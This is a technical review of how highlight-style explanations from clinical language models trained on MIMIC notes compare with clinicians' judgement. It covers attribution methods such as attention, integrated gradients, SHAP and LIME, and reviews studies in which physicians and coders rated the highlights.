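# Do the highlighted words match clinicians' judgement? Explanation quality in clinical text models trained on MIMIC-III notes

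## The notes, the models and what a highlight claims

Language models can turn hospital staff's notes about patients into labels, such as a diagnosis code for billing or the probability that a patient will return within thirty days. The models are neural networks with a hundred million or more adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from these numbers why a model produced a particular label. Developers therefore often show the label next to the note and colour the words that supposedly led to it, which together are called a highlight. Researchers have produced many highlights, asked clinicians what they think of them, and tested how much the highlighted words influenced the model's output.

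An invented discharge note, far shorter than a real one, is enough to show the difficulty:

> Admitted after a fall at home. Head scan showed no bleeding.  
> Known **atrial fibrillation**, takes warfarin.  
> Discharged home, clinic visit in two weeks.

Suppose a model assigns this note the code 427.31 and highlights the two words in bold. In the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the code stands for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can send clots to the brain. Doctors prescribe warfarin, an anti-clotting drug, to many people with atrial fibrillation, but also to people with leg clots or mechanical heart valves. The highlight looks right because a person justifying the code would point to the same two words, but it cannot show whether the model used them.

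### One hospital's notes

Real clinical notes are hard to obtain because a hospital must remove anything that could identify a patient before sharing them. Most of the research has relied on one collection, MIMIC-III (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care). *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the records of 38,597 adults treated in the intensive care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012, along with those of 7,870 newborns. The patients were very sick, and 11.5% of the adult admissions ended in death. The collection includes vital signs, laboratory results, drug records and about two million pieces of free text, among them progress notes, discharge summaries and reports on scans and electrocardiograms.

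Clinicians use free text to communicate with each other, pass information to patients and document plans for care, as Johnson, Pollard and colleagues observe in *MIMIC-IV-Note* (2023). They did not write the notes with research in mind. A doctor who writes "takes warfarin" is informing the next doctor, and leaves out what that doctor can be expected to know. Trained professionals at the hospital later review the signed notes and assign diagnosis codes for the billing records, according to *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023).

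These notes became the standard research text because they were available. When MIMIC-III came out, it was the only freely accessible critical care database of its kind, and anyone who completes a course on protecting research participants and signs a data use agreement can analyse it without further restriction. Intensive care records are also unusually dense because staff monitor patients so closely. *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models* (Wornow, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 84 models built on medical records and found that almost every language model trained on clinical text had used MIMIC-III as its only clinical source. Such models do not reflect diseases, treatments or practices that arrived after 2012. This matters for the invented patient because newer anticoagulants have since taken over much of warfarin's role, so a model that learned to associate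 atrial fibrillation with warfarin learned the prescribing practice of that time.

MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, covers 2008 to 2019, includes emergency department patients as well as intensive care patients, and has both ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes. It has fewer types of notes than MIMIC-III, with 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports but no progress notes. To protect privacy, the curators cut the social history and discharge instructions from the summaries. They regarded those sections as irrelevant to medical care, which is doubtful for predicting readmission, since the social history would normally record whether a patient who falls lives alone. The two databases also overlap from 2008 to 2012, and MIMIC-IV uses new patient identifiers, so a researcher who trains on one and tests on the other cannot use the identifiers to find patients who are in both. The curators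 have therefore released a subset of MIMIC-III that excludes the shared patients.

### From notes to labels

Before a model processes a note, software splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one. A common word such as "fall" stays whole, while a rarer one such as "fibrillation" may be split into several pieces. Each piece can then receive its own score in a highlight. The model represents every token as a list of numbers and revises each list using the others, so "fall" in "a fall at home" ends up with different numbers from "fall" in "a fall in blood pressure". BERT, which Google released in 2018, does this with layers of attention, which update each token's numbers using a weighted mixture of the other tokens' numbers.

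In pretraining, the first of two training stages, the developers hide some of the tokens in a text and adjust the model until it restores them well. BERT also learns to predict whether one passage followed another in the original. Pretraining needs no human labels, and BERT's developers used Wikipedia and a collection of books. Hospital notes, with their abbreviations and broken grammar, are a poor match for those sources, so several groups continued pretraining on MIMIC-III. Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath (2020) report in *ClinicalBERT* that their model restored 85.7% of hidden tokens in clinical notes, compared with 49.5% for ordinary BERT.

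Fine-tuning comes next and does need labels. BERT places a special token at the start of each text, and the final list of numbers for that token, h, serves as a summary of the whole passage. For readmission, Huang and colleagues compute

P(readmission) = σ(W·h)

where W is a set of learned weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts W and the network beneath it until the probabilities fit the known outcomes. A simple coding model works the same way, with one output for each code. The developers supply notes and labels, never reasons. Any pattern in the notes that predicts the label will reduce the error, whether or not it makes medical sense.

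Length adds a complication. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time and a MIMIC note can run to 8,500, so developers cut long records into chunks. Huang and colleagues score each of the n chunks and combine the highest score with the mean:

P = (P_max + P_mean · n/2) / (1 + n/2)

With four chunks, a highest score of 0.8 and a mean score of 0.3, the patient's probability is 0.47. Even well-chosen words from the highest-scoring chunk would account for only part of that figure.

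Two models from 2019 share the name ClinicalBERT. Huang and colleagues built theirs for readmission and released it with the fine-tuned predictor. Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, built general-purpose models for other researchers to fine-tune, in four variants: they started either from BERT or from BioBERT, which had already had further training on biomedical research articles, and continued on either all MIMIC-III notes or discharge summaries alone. The variant that started from BioBERT and used all the notes circulates as Bio_ClinicalBERT. On a test of whether one clinical sentence follows from another it scored 82.7%, against 77.6% for BERT. The groups also handled test data differently. Huang and colleagues kept their test admissions out of pretraining, whereas Alsentzer and colleagues left in notes that reappear in some of their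 test sets and judged the effect negligible. Both warn that the notes come from a single hospital, and Huang and colleagues advise hospitals to retrain on their own records. (Clinical-BERT, with a hyphen, is a different model, which *Multimodal integration strategies for clinical application in oncology* lists among those that combine images and text.)

BERT and its descendants are encoders, which turn text into numbers and do not write. In 2026 they are used alongside large language models, which do write and are hundreds of times bigger. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds on medical coding. The encoder, PLM-ICD, joins a pretrained network to a separate attention pattern for each code. The other systems were teams of language-model agents that look up terms in the official ICD index, as human coders do. The measure was F1, which balances the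 share of assigned codes that are correct against the share of correct codes found. With every code assignment counted equally, PLM-ICD scored 0.48 and the best agent system 0.43. The agent system scored higher, 0.28 to 0.25, when every code counted equally, so that rare codes weighed as much as common ones.

PLM-ICD had an advantage because it was trained on notes from the same intensive care units as the test notes. However, it can assign only codes that appeared in its training data, while the agents can in principle assign any of the roughly 70,000 codes in the American version of ICD-10. Language models have also improved a great deal since that comparison, so its narrow result for common codes is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. Encoders remain attractive for practical reasons. A hospital can run and retrain one on its own machines, and a researcher with access to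 the full network can trace how each token affected the output.

### A code has a source in the note, an outcome may not

A human coder reads the documentation, looks up the condition in the index, and checks the ICD hierarchy for the most specific code that applies, which takes about half an hour for an average inpatient case. A correct code should therefore have a source in the text. In the invented note, the second line contains the source of 427.31. The word "warfarin" is good evidence for a different code, V58.61, long-term use of anticoagulants. An expert can mark the supporting passage before any model runs, and a model's highlight can then be compared with it. The codes themselves are not fully reliable, and Motzfeldt and colleagues mention existing doubts about treating those in MIMIC as a gold standard.

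Outcome prediction gets its labels from later events. Huang and colleagues counted an admission as positive if the patient was readmitted within 30 days. They excluded newborns and patients who died in hospital, which left 2,963 positive cases and 42,358 negative ones. No phrase in the invented note determines whether its patient will be readmitted. The fall may be a sign of frailty, warfarin makes any later bleed more dangerous, and the clinic visit might prevent problems, so a doctor could argue that each is relevant. ClinicalBERT's accuracy is consistent with this uncertainty. Given discharge summaries for one patient who returned and one who did not, it ranked the returning patient higher about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers required four in five of its alarms to be correct, it caught about a quarter of the readmissions. A highlight on "fall" marks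 a risk factor at best, and two competent doctors may disagree about whether the word should be highlighted.

### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that earlier work often conflated: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The distinction is now common in clinical work. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) applies it to diagnosis codes, and *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) applies it to forecasts of dementia.

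Two hypothetical models both assign 427.31 to the invented note. The diagnosis model responds to the words "atrial fibrillation" and drops the code without them. The warfarin model has learned to respond to "warfarin" and "fall" as a shortcut, because most patients in its training data who took warfarin and had fallen also had atrial fibrillation. It would assign 427.31 even if the note didn't mention the diagnosis. If both outputs highlight **atrial fibrillation**, a coder will find the highlight equally convincing each time, even though it is faithful only to the diagnosis model.

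A faithful highlight for the warfarin model would mark "warfarin" and "fall". A coder would reject it, since a fall is not evidence of an irregular heartbeat and the patient might be taking warfarin for a leg clot. This implausible highlight is the more useful of the two because it shows the coder that the model is likely to give a heart code to the next patient who takes warfarin for some other reason and falls.

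Clinicians' approval therefore cannot establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also exclude expert-labelled answers from tests of faithfulness, because such answers reflect what a model ought to do. Better decisions by users would not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make fewer mistakes, even though the highlights had no connection with how the model worked.

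An illustration from Huang and colleagues shows how easily plausibility and faithfulness can be confused. They display one of ClinicalBERT's 144 attention mechanisms on a sentence about heart failure, where it concentrates on "chronic" and "acute", and remark that "chronic" is intuitively a predictor of readmission. That is a doctor's intuition, and it supports plausibility. They also show that the model's measure of similarity between medical terms tracks physicians' ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67, which is evidence of what the model has learned. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, caution that a model need not use what it has learned when it makes a particular prediction. They also warn that a convincing but unfaithful explanation can lead people to over-trust a model that relies on something it should not.

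The warfarin model is invented, but real models show the same gap, including large language models that give their reasons in words. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) checked whether the clinical concepts that such models cited had driven their answers. This was true of 19.2% of the cited symptoms and 31.8% of the anatomical terms, the highest share for any type of concept.

Jacovi and Goldberg treat a highlight as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more to the model than others, which can be tested, for instance by deleting the words and running the model again. Such a claim also assumes that each part contributes independently of the rest. Suppose a third model assigns code 427.31 whenever it finds either "atrial fibrillation" or "warfarin". Deleting one term from the invented note changes nothing because the other remains, and separate scores for each word cannot show that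 either term is enough. Any highlight simplifies the model's calculation, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails. They propose judging how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input, so the same method could be good enough for atrial fibrillation codes but useless for readmission.

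## How the highlighted words are produced

An attribution method scores each token by its influence on the probability of one code. A display program then joins the tokens into words and colours those with high scores. The scores come from attention weights the model has already computed, from how sensitive the output is to the numbers that represent each token, or from altering the text and running the model again.

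### Attention weights

In PLM-ICD, every code has its own attention pattern. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, used a slightly modified version in which the calculation is easy to follow. From the final list of numbers for token n, the model computes two further lists, a key k_n and a value v_n. Each code j has a learned list of its own, c_j. The attention weight of token n for code j is

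a_jn = exp(c_j · k_n) / Σ_m exp(c_j · k_m)

The product c_j · k_n is large when the token's key fits the code, and the division makes each code's weights add up to 1 across the note. The model then uses these weights to average the values and converts the result into a probability. In the invented note, most of the weight for 427.31 might fall on "fibrillation", and most of the weight for the anticoagulant code, V58.61, on "warfarin".

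These weights require no extra computation, and most earlier work on explainable coding used them as highlights without comparing them with anything else. But each weight belongs to a position in the note, and by the last layer the numbers at that position may encode other words. The full stop after "warfarin" could carry information about the whole line. Edin and colleagues suspect that this happens often, because nothing in training penalises the model for storing context in punctuation. Attention rollout is meant to trace the weights back to the original words by averaging the weights from each layer's attention mechanisms and multiplying the results across layers, but it did poorly in their tests.

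A readmission model such as Huang and colleagues' ClinicalBERT has 144 general attention patterns rather than a separate one for each label, so whoever makes the highlight must pick one or average several. Researchers also dispute whether attention explains a model's output at all.

### Gradients

Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, x_n. The gradient ∂f_j/∂x_n is the rate at which the output for code j, written f_j, changes as those numbers change. Input-times-gradient multiplies the two lists entry by entry (⊙) and takes the length of the result:

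s_jn = ‖x_n ⊙ ∂f_j/∂x_n‖

Suppose that "warfarin" is represented by the list (3, −4) and that its gradient for code 427.31 is (0.1, 0.1). A BERT-sized model would use 768 numbers instead of two. Multiplying the matching numbers gives (0.3, −0.4), which has length √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Because a length is never negative, this score cannot show whether the word raised or lowered the output. Adding the two products gives −0.1, which suggests that "warfarin" counted slightly against the code, but a display based on lengths would still colour it as support.

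A gradient also describes only very small changes. When the probability of a code is already close to 1, further evidence hardly moves it, and even the decisive word can have a tiny gradient. Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline b that contains no content and moving in a straight line to the real note:

IG_jn = (x_n − b_n) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂f_j/∂x_n (b + α(x − b)) dα

The method averages the gradient along the path from the baseline to the note and multiplies it by the distance between them. Added up over all tokens, the entries equal the difference between the model's outputs for the note and the baseline. Edin and colleagues also take vector lengths here, so their scores need not add up to that difference.

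The scores depend on the choice of baseline. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) explained a classifier that rates medical research articles for methodological rigour. They used 30 steps and a baseline of 512 filler tokens. The classifier gave this baseline an 11.7% probability of being rigorous, so the scores accounted for each prediction's distance from 11.7% rather than from zero. *Group-Sparse Manifold-Aware Integrated Gradients for Multimodal Transformers on EHR Trajectories*, which deals with sequences of codes in health records, argues that such sequences have no principled baseline and uses the average of the input lists instead. With either baseline, most points along the path don't correspond to any text that someone could write.

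Edin and colleagues noticed that attention and input-times-gradient tended to go wrong on different tokens. Their own method, AttInGrad, multiplies the two:

AttInGrad_jn = a_jn · ‖x_n ⊙ ∂f_j/∂x_n‖

With invented numbers for code 427.31, the calculation runs as follows.

| Token | Attention | Input × gradient | AttInGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| fibrillation | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.180 |
| warfarin | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
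| full stop after "warfarin" | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.018 |

Attention alone ranks the full stop first. AttInGrad multiplies attention by the gradient score, which is so low for the full stop that it drops to last place, and "fibrillation" comes out well ahead. AttInGrad matched human-marked evidence better than either attention or the gradient score alone.

### Altering the text

Occlusion removes or masks one token, runs the model again and records the fall in the output:

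s_jn = f_j(note) − f_j(note without n)

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the model. Suppose a model gives the invented note a probability of 0.90 for 427.31. The probability is 0.80 without "warfarin", 0.60 without "atrial fibrillation" and 0.10 without both. Occlusion then gives "atrial fibrillation", treated as one unit, a score of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 and "warfarin" a score of 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. The two scores add up to 0.40, but removing both terms lowers the probability by 0.80. When only one term is removed, the other still provides some of the same support for the code, so occlusion misses the contribution they share.

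SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It considers every subset S of the other words, measures what adding word n does to the output, and takes a weighted average:

φ_jn = Σ_S [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] · [f_j(S with n) − f_j(S)]

N is the number of words. With two terms, there are only two cases to average for each term. Adding "atrial fibrillation" raises the output from 0.10 to 0.80 in a note with neither term, and from 0.60 to 0.90 in a note that already has "warfarin". The score for "atrial fibrillation" is therefore (0.70 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.50. The score for "warfarin" is (0.50 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.30. The two scores add up to 0.80, which is the total rise in output from 0.10 with neither term to 0.90 with both.

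LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many copies of the note with random words missing, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. It chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ_z π(z) · [f_j(z) − w_0 − Σ_n w_n z_n]²

where z_n is 1 if a copy keeps word n and 0 if it does not, and π(z) gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. The weights w_n are the scores. If the full note counts 1, the copies missing one term 0.5 each and the copy missing both 0.1, the best fit gives "atrial fibrillation" 0.38 and "warfarin" 0.18.

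| Method | atrial fibrillation | warfarin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| SHAP | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The three methods rank the terms in the same order here but give them different scores. With a cut-off of 0.25, a SHAP display would colour both terms, while the other two would colour only the diagnosis. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) counts the failure of LIME's scores to add up as a practical weakness, because a reader cannot check whether the list of reasons is complete. LIME's scores can also change from one run to the next because it chooses which words to remove at random. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) attributes LIME's continued popularity to its speed and its ability to work with any model.

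All three methods give the model text with gaps. A doctor would not write "Known, takes warfarin", and the model's response to it may be a poor guide to how it responds to real notes. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model fill the gaps so that every altered copy reads fluently, but the added words also affect the score. If "takes warfarin" becomes "takes aspirin", the score measures the effect of replacing warfarin with aspirin rather than the effect of removing it.

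### Length, cost and the cut-off

BERT can process only 512 tokens at once, so PLM-ICD splits a long note into segments, encodes each one and applies the attention pattern for each code across all of them together. A highlight can therefore draw on the whole note. Edin and colleagues cut notes only after 6,000 tokens, and few of their notes were longer. Newer encoders need less splitting. BioClinical ModernBERT, which Sved and Lu (2026) used for coding in *SHIFAMIND*, can process 8,192 tokens at once. A word beyond the cut cannot affect the output or appear in a highlight, even if it is the best evidence in the record.

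Attention requires far less computation than gradient methods because it produces weights for every code in the same run that makes the prediction. Gradient methods need a separate backward calculation for each code, and integrated gradients repeats that calculation at every step. With 30 steps per code, explaining 14 codes, about the average in Edin and colleagues' test notes, takes 420 calculations. A system with thousands of possible codes will therefore normally explain only the codes it assigns, so a reviewer sees no highlights for a code that the model missed.

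Note length is the main problem for methods that alter the text. Computing exact SHAP scores for just 20 words would require more than a million altered copies. KernelSHAP instead estimates the scores from a sample of copies, using a weighted linear fit like LIME's, but it is still slow on long notes. Edin and colleagues needed around 45 minutes on a high-end graphics processor to explain one example with LIME and KernelSHAP, longer than a human coder needs for an average inpatient case.

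Zhou and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from 2024, could score the tokens instead. Over ten rounds it chose which tokens to mask and received the classifier's new outputs, then gave every token a score. The researchers masked tokens in the order of their scores and averaged the resulting shift in the classifier's probability. The shift was 0.222 for SHAP, 0.225 for integrated gradients and at most 0.029 for GPT-4o. Stronger models may well do better by now. SHAP and integrated gradients, the two established methods, did almost equally well on this test, but their scores for individual tokens had a correlation of only 0.367, so they can highlight rather different words for the same output.

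Next, the display program has to rejoin split words. If "fibrillation" consists of three pieces with scores of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15, the word scores 0.30 by addition, 0.15 by taking the highest piece and 0.10 by averaging. Addition suits SHAP, whose scores are shares of a total. But when scores are always positive, addition favours long words that the tokenizer has cut into many pieces, as it often does with medical terms. Zhou and colleagues left the pieces separate and listed rejoining them into whole words as future work.

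In Edin and colleagues' test notes, attention often gave high scores to tokens without a letter or digit, such as punctuation. These tokens made up 32.2% of the text but only 5.8% of the passages that human experts had marked as evidence. Setting their scores to zero brought the attention highlights closer to the marked evidence. But if the model does store information at those positions, the edited highlights are more pleasant to read and less faithful to the model.

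Someone must then decide how many words to highlight. Edin and colleagues chose the cut-off that best reproduced the experts' markings on a separate set of 60 notes, so even a method that doesn't learn from marked evidence needed some of it to set the threshold. When every token falls below the threshold, the reader sees a code with no highlighted words. Rietberg, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate and Reliable Classification of Unstructured Reports on Their Diagnostic Goal*, avoided this by always taking the top five words. They were sorting Dutch reports on brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis by the reason for the scan. A fixed number is simple, but it produces five words even when the classification depended almost entirely on one.

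### LIME on kidney-stone discharge summaries

That last problem is clear in real notes. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2025), Miok, Klemen and colleagues collected 467 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries of adults with kidney stones. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT that accepts longer texts, to predict whether each patient stayed in hospital longer than the group's median. They cut the summaries off at 1,024 tokens and used LIME to explain the predictions in three small demonstrations.

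The first experiment removed LIME's ten top-ranked tokens, one at a time, from each of 20 test summaries and recorded the model's confidence after every removal. Confidence typically dropped sharply after the first one or two removals and barely moved after the third or fourth. Removing random tokens instead produced a gentler, more even decline. LIME had therefore found words that affected the model's confidence, but only at the very top of its list. Highlighting all ten would encourage clinicians to read meaning into six or seven words that made almost no difference.

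The second demonstration pooled those top-ten lists, 200 tokens in all, and counted which tokens came up most often. Underscores, numbers and words such as "no", "and" and "Your" were among the most frequent. Medical terms such as "pain", "blood", "ureteral" and "cystoscopy" (an examination of the bladder with a camera) stood out only after the researchers filtered out stopwords and symbols. Miok and colleagues treat this as a weakness of LIME, and it may be, but some of the filtered tokens could matter to the prediction. The word "no" is important in a clinical note because "no bleeding" and "bleeding" call for different treatment. MIMIC-IV has underscores where its curators removed names and dates, so a model could have learned to associate many underscores with longer stays. In that case LIME's output would be accurate, and the problem would be the model's reliance on underscores. Token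 counts alone cannot show whether the problem is in LIME or in the model.

For the third demonstration, the researchers wrote a short note about a 65-year-old woman with diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease who arrives with chest pain and shortness of breath. LIME produced 500 copies of the note with random tokens masked. The model still gave 86 of them (17.2%) a probability above 0.75 for a long stay. One copy scored 0.778 without the shortness of breath, the word "chest" or the plan to admit the patient, and some of the 86 had only ten tokens left. LIME fits its formula to the model's outputs on copies like these, so its scores partly reflect how the model handles incoherent text.

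The demonstration is weaker evidence of a problem than it appears. The model was trained only on kidney-stone patients, so a note about chest pain was unfamiliar even before LIME removed any words. The paper also gives no score for the intact note, and a result of 0.778 would be much more worrying if that score were 0.80 than if it were 0.99. The model was probably not very good. *TT-XAI* (Miok, Škrlj and colleagues, 2025) trained ModernBERT on the same 467 summaries with the same limit of 1,024 tokens and reached about 67% accuracy, compared with 53% for always answering "long stay". Many of those summaries ran past 6,000 tokens, so the model never received most of their text. One would expect messy highlights from such a model with any explanation method.

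Miok and colleagues also list instability among LIME's faults, but they did not rerun LIME on the same note to see how much the scores changed, and they did not test SHAP or any gradient method. Their results show that these problems occur, but not how common they are in better models or with other diagnoses.

*TT-XAI* partly remedies this by letting LIME remove only keywords and recognised medical terms. On 20 long-stay cases, the average area under the deletion curve fell from 0.742 to 0.668, where a lower figure means that removing the top-ranked words hurt the prediction more. However, if the model relies on "Your" or on underscores, LIME can't detect this when it isn't allowed to remove them.

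### Grouping tokens into medical concepts

Clinicians read "atrial fibrillation" as one diagnosis, so a highlight on "atrial" alone is irritating even when its score is calculated correctly. One version of SHAP, the partition explainer, arranges neighbouring tokens into a tree of nested groups and masks whole groups at a time. *Using clinical notes to identify children with speech-language delay* took its phrase scores directly from the branches of that tree. This keeps "atrial fibrillation" together, but it can only join adjacent words, so it would not connect "atrial fibrillation" in one paragraph with "irregular heartbeat" in another.

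*CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) predicts the risk of psychosis from clinical interviews, using 944 transcripts from 24 clinics. The system groups text by meaning. It maps what the patient said to symptom domains, uses a language model to write summaries, and classifies the result with a BERT model. SHAP explanations can then be given in terms of symptoms instead of individual words. The 28 clinical experts who evaluated the explanation formats strongly preferred the concept-based ones.

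Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, look for concepts inside the model. They used MIMIC-IV notes to predict death within 30 days of discharge, and one of their models was Bio_ClinicalBERT. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each token's internal numbers as a combination of at most 64 features from a dictionary of 8,192. Each feature starts out as an unnamed direction in the model's numbers. To name it, the researchers gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the ten passages in which the feature was most active. Gemini wrote a description, judged whether the feature was related to mortality, and for diagnoses chose an ICD-10 code from a list of retrieved candidates.

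The score of a concept k for one note is

A_k = Σ_n z_nk (g_n · d_k)

where z_nk is the activity of the feature at token n, d_k is its direction and g_n is the gradient of the output at that token. This is input-times-gradient again, with concepts in place of tokens and with the sign kept. Features labelled palliative care and worsening chronic lung disease pushed predictions towards death, while features for walking independently pushed strongly the other way. On 30 notes, the scores ranked concepts almost exactly as removing each one and rerunning the model did, with a correlation of 0.976.

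That figure supports the arithmetic but not the labels the language model gave the features. No clinician checked those labels, and one of the features that most lowered predicted risk was labelled "discharge mentions", which sounds more like a documentation habit than a sign of recovery. The labels also affect the model itself, because Mu and Chen ran the labelling three times and, during fine-tuning, subtracted every feature that all three runs called a formatting or de-identification artefact unrelated to mortality. They acknowledge that some of these features may carry valid clinical information.

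Sved and Lu's coding model, ShifaMind, has 160 named concepts built in, including "fibrillation" and "anticoagulation". It predicts the 50 most common codes in MIMIC-IV about as well as the strongest conventional model they tested. For each concept, a learned query gathers evidence from the note, and the codes depend on the average of what all the queries gather. The concept scores that clinicians see come from a separate part of the network, trained with simple rules to detect whether the note mentions a concept without negating it. The model does not use these scores to predict codes, so changing them would not change its predictions. A coder could still see a high "fibrillation" score next to the code for atrial fibrillation and think the score explains the code.

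## Asking clinicians to rate the highlights

The most direct way to check whether a highlight matches clinical judgement is to show a clinician the highlight and the code, and ask whether the highlight explains the code. This measures plausibility, not faithfulness, and the approval rate depends heavily on who rates the highlights and what they see. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* criticizes research on explainable coding for relying on physicians' qualitative assessments without consistent criteria.

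### One physician and a hundred codes

Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, set the format that later studies copied. They built CAML, a network that assigns codes to MIMIC-III discharge summaries and, like PLM-ICD, has a separate attention pattern for each code. They drew 100 predicted codes at random from the test notes. For each code, they took the four consecutive words that each of four methods scored highest and added five words of context on either side. One physician saw the code, its description and the four snippets, but not the names of the methods. He selected every snippet that adequately explained the code and could mark the best ones as "highly informative".

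Three of the methods explained predictive models: CAML (through its attention), an ordinary convolutional network (CNN), and a logistic regression that gives each word a fixed weight for each code. The fourth used no predictive model. It searched the note for the four words most similar to the code's official description, giving rare words more weight.

| Method | Informative, out of 100 | Of which highly informative |
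|---|---|---|
| Text matching | 48 | 20 |
| CAML | 46 | 22 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| CNN | 36 | 13 |

Text matching scored two codes ahead of CAML in the first column and two behind in the second. With 100 codes, each figure in the first column has a margin of error of about ten points, so this is a tie. The comparison also favoured text matching, as Mullenbach and colleagues acknowledge, because they left out cases in which no words in the note matched the description. These were about 12% of the note-code pairs in the test set. Counting them as failures would lower text matching's 48 to about 42, although CAML might have done worse on them too.

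The tie with text matching weakens the case for CAML's attention as an explanation. Text matching would return the same snippet whichever model it was meant to explain, even one that assigned codes at random, so a method can earn CAML's level of approval without using any information about the model. The physician also rejected more than half of the snippets from every method.

In one published example, for systolic heart failure, text matching selected a passage about normal "pulmonary artery systolic pressure", which has little in common with the code's description beyond the word "systolic". CAML selected a passage about a leaking heart valve. Logistic regression selected "pump systolic dysfunction". The physician accepted only this one of the four snippets and marked it highly informative. Yet logistic regression was by far the least accurate of the three models at assigning codes.

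*Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) reused these 100 judgements to evaluate a different method, a set of simple linear models trained to copy the outputs of a CAML variant. By then the records no longer showed which method had produced which snippet, so the researchers reran the methods to find out. In their imperfect reconstruction, CAML scored 54 out of 99 and text matching 48, which reversed the original order. They then trained a classifier to imitate the physician. It matched his judgements on unseen snippets 67% of the time, and by its ratings the linear models beat the CAML variant's own attention by 65 to 48.

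### Coders and lay readers

Human raters later came to the opposite conclusion about linear copies. In *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022) used a more accurate coding model called RAC (Read, Attend, and Code). They compared snippets from its attention with snippets from linear models trained to imitate it (distillation). Each snippet was again four words with five more on either side. They used the 3,813 cases in which both versions predicted the same code, hid which method produced each snippet and shuffled the order. Six certified professional coders and two annotators with no coding experience rated each snippet as highly informative, informative or irrelevant.

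| Raters | Attention snippets accepted | Distillation snippets accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Professional coders | 62.3% | 9.4% |
| Lay annotators | 79.8% | 57.3% |

The coders rejected almost all of the distillation snippets, which makes the previous year's imitation physician look like a poor substitute for a human one, though the two studies explained different models. The lay annotators also preferred attention, but they accepted more than half of the distillation snippets. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the lay annotators' limited medical knowledge. A string of clinical terms can look like evidence to someone who doesn't know which disease the terms belong to.

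Professional coders are not treating clinicians, but they suit this task because they decide every day which documentation supports a code. The study reports one verdict per snippet for each group, and managers supervised both groups to keep the annotation consistent. Its figures therefore cannot show how often two coders working independently would disagree. Studies with a single rater cannot show this either, and they are still being published. In *Explaining care need assessment surveys*, Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues (2025) extracted key phrases from German applications for long-term care benefits, and one author alone judged whether each phrase fitted its category.

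### Highlights for wrong predictions

Mullenbach and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both collected ratings of highlights for codes that a model had predicted, and neither reported the ratings for correct and incorrect codes separately. On average, about 71% of CAML's eight most confident codes for a note were correct, so its sample of 100 probably included a fair number of wrong ones. A physician who rejects a snippet for a wrong code may be objecting to the code rather than to the choice of words.

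van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2022), in *This Patient Looks Like That Patient*, did make the separation. Their model, ProtoPatient, reads the parts of a MIMIC-III record that staff would know at admission and predicts the diagnoses that the patient will have at discharge. For each diagnosis it learns a prototype, a typical pattern drawn from earlier patients, and it uses attention to pick out the parts of the new note to compare with that prototype. Two doctors, one specialist and one resident, went through 20 random patient letters with 203 diagnoses in total. They found the highlighted words mostly relevant for 150 of the 203, or 74%. The 203 include 44 diagnoses that the model had missed.

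| | Mostly relevant | Partially | Hardly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 78 | 3 | 7 | 88 |
| False alarms | 50 | 12 | 9 | 71 |
| Missed diagnoses | 22 | 10 | 12 | 44 |
| All | 150 | 25 | 28 | 203 |

The doctors rated the highlights mostly relevant for 89% of ProtoPatient's correct predictions, but also for 70% of its false alarms. Relevant highlights were therefore only a weak sign that a prediction was correct. Of the 159 diagnoses the model predicted, 55% were correct, compared with 61% of those with mostly relevant highlights. Some of the false alarms may have been real conditions that nobody coded, in which case the model was right more often than these figures show.

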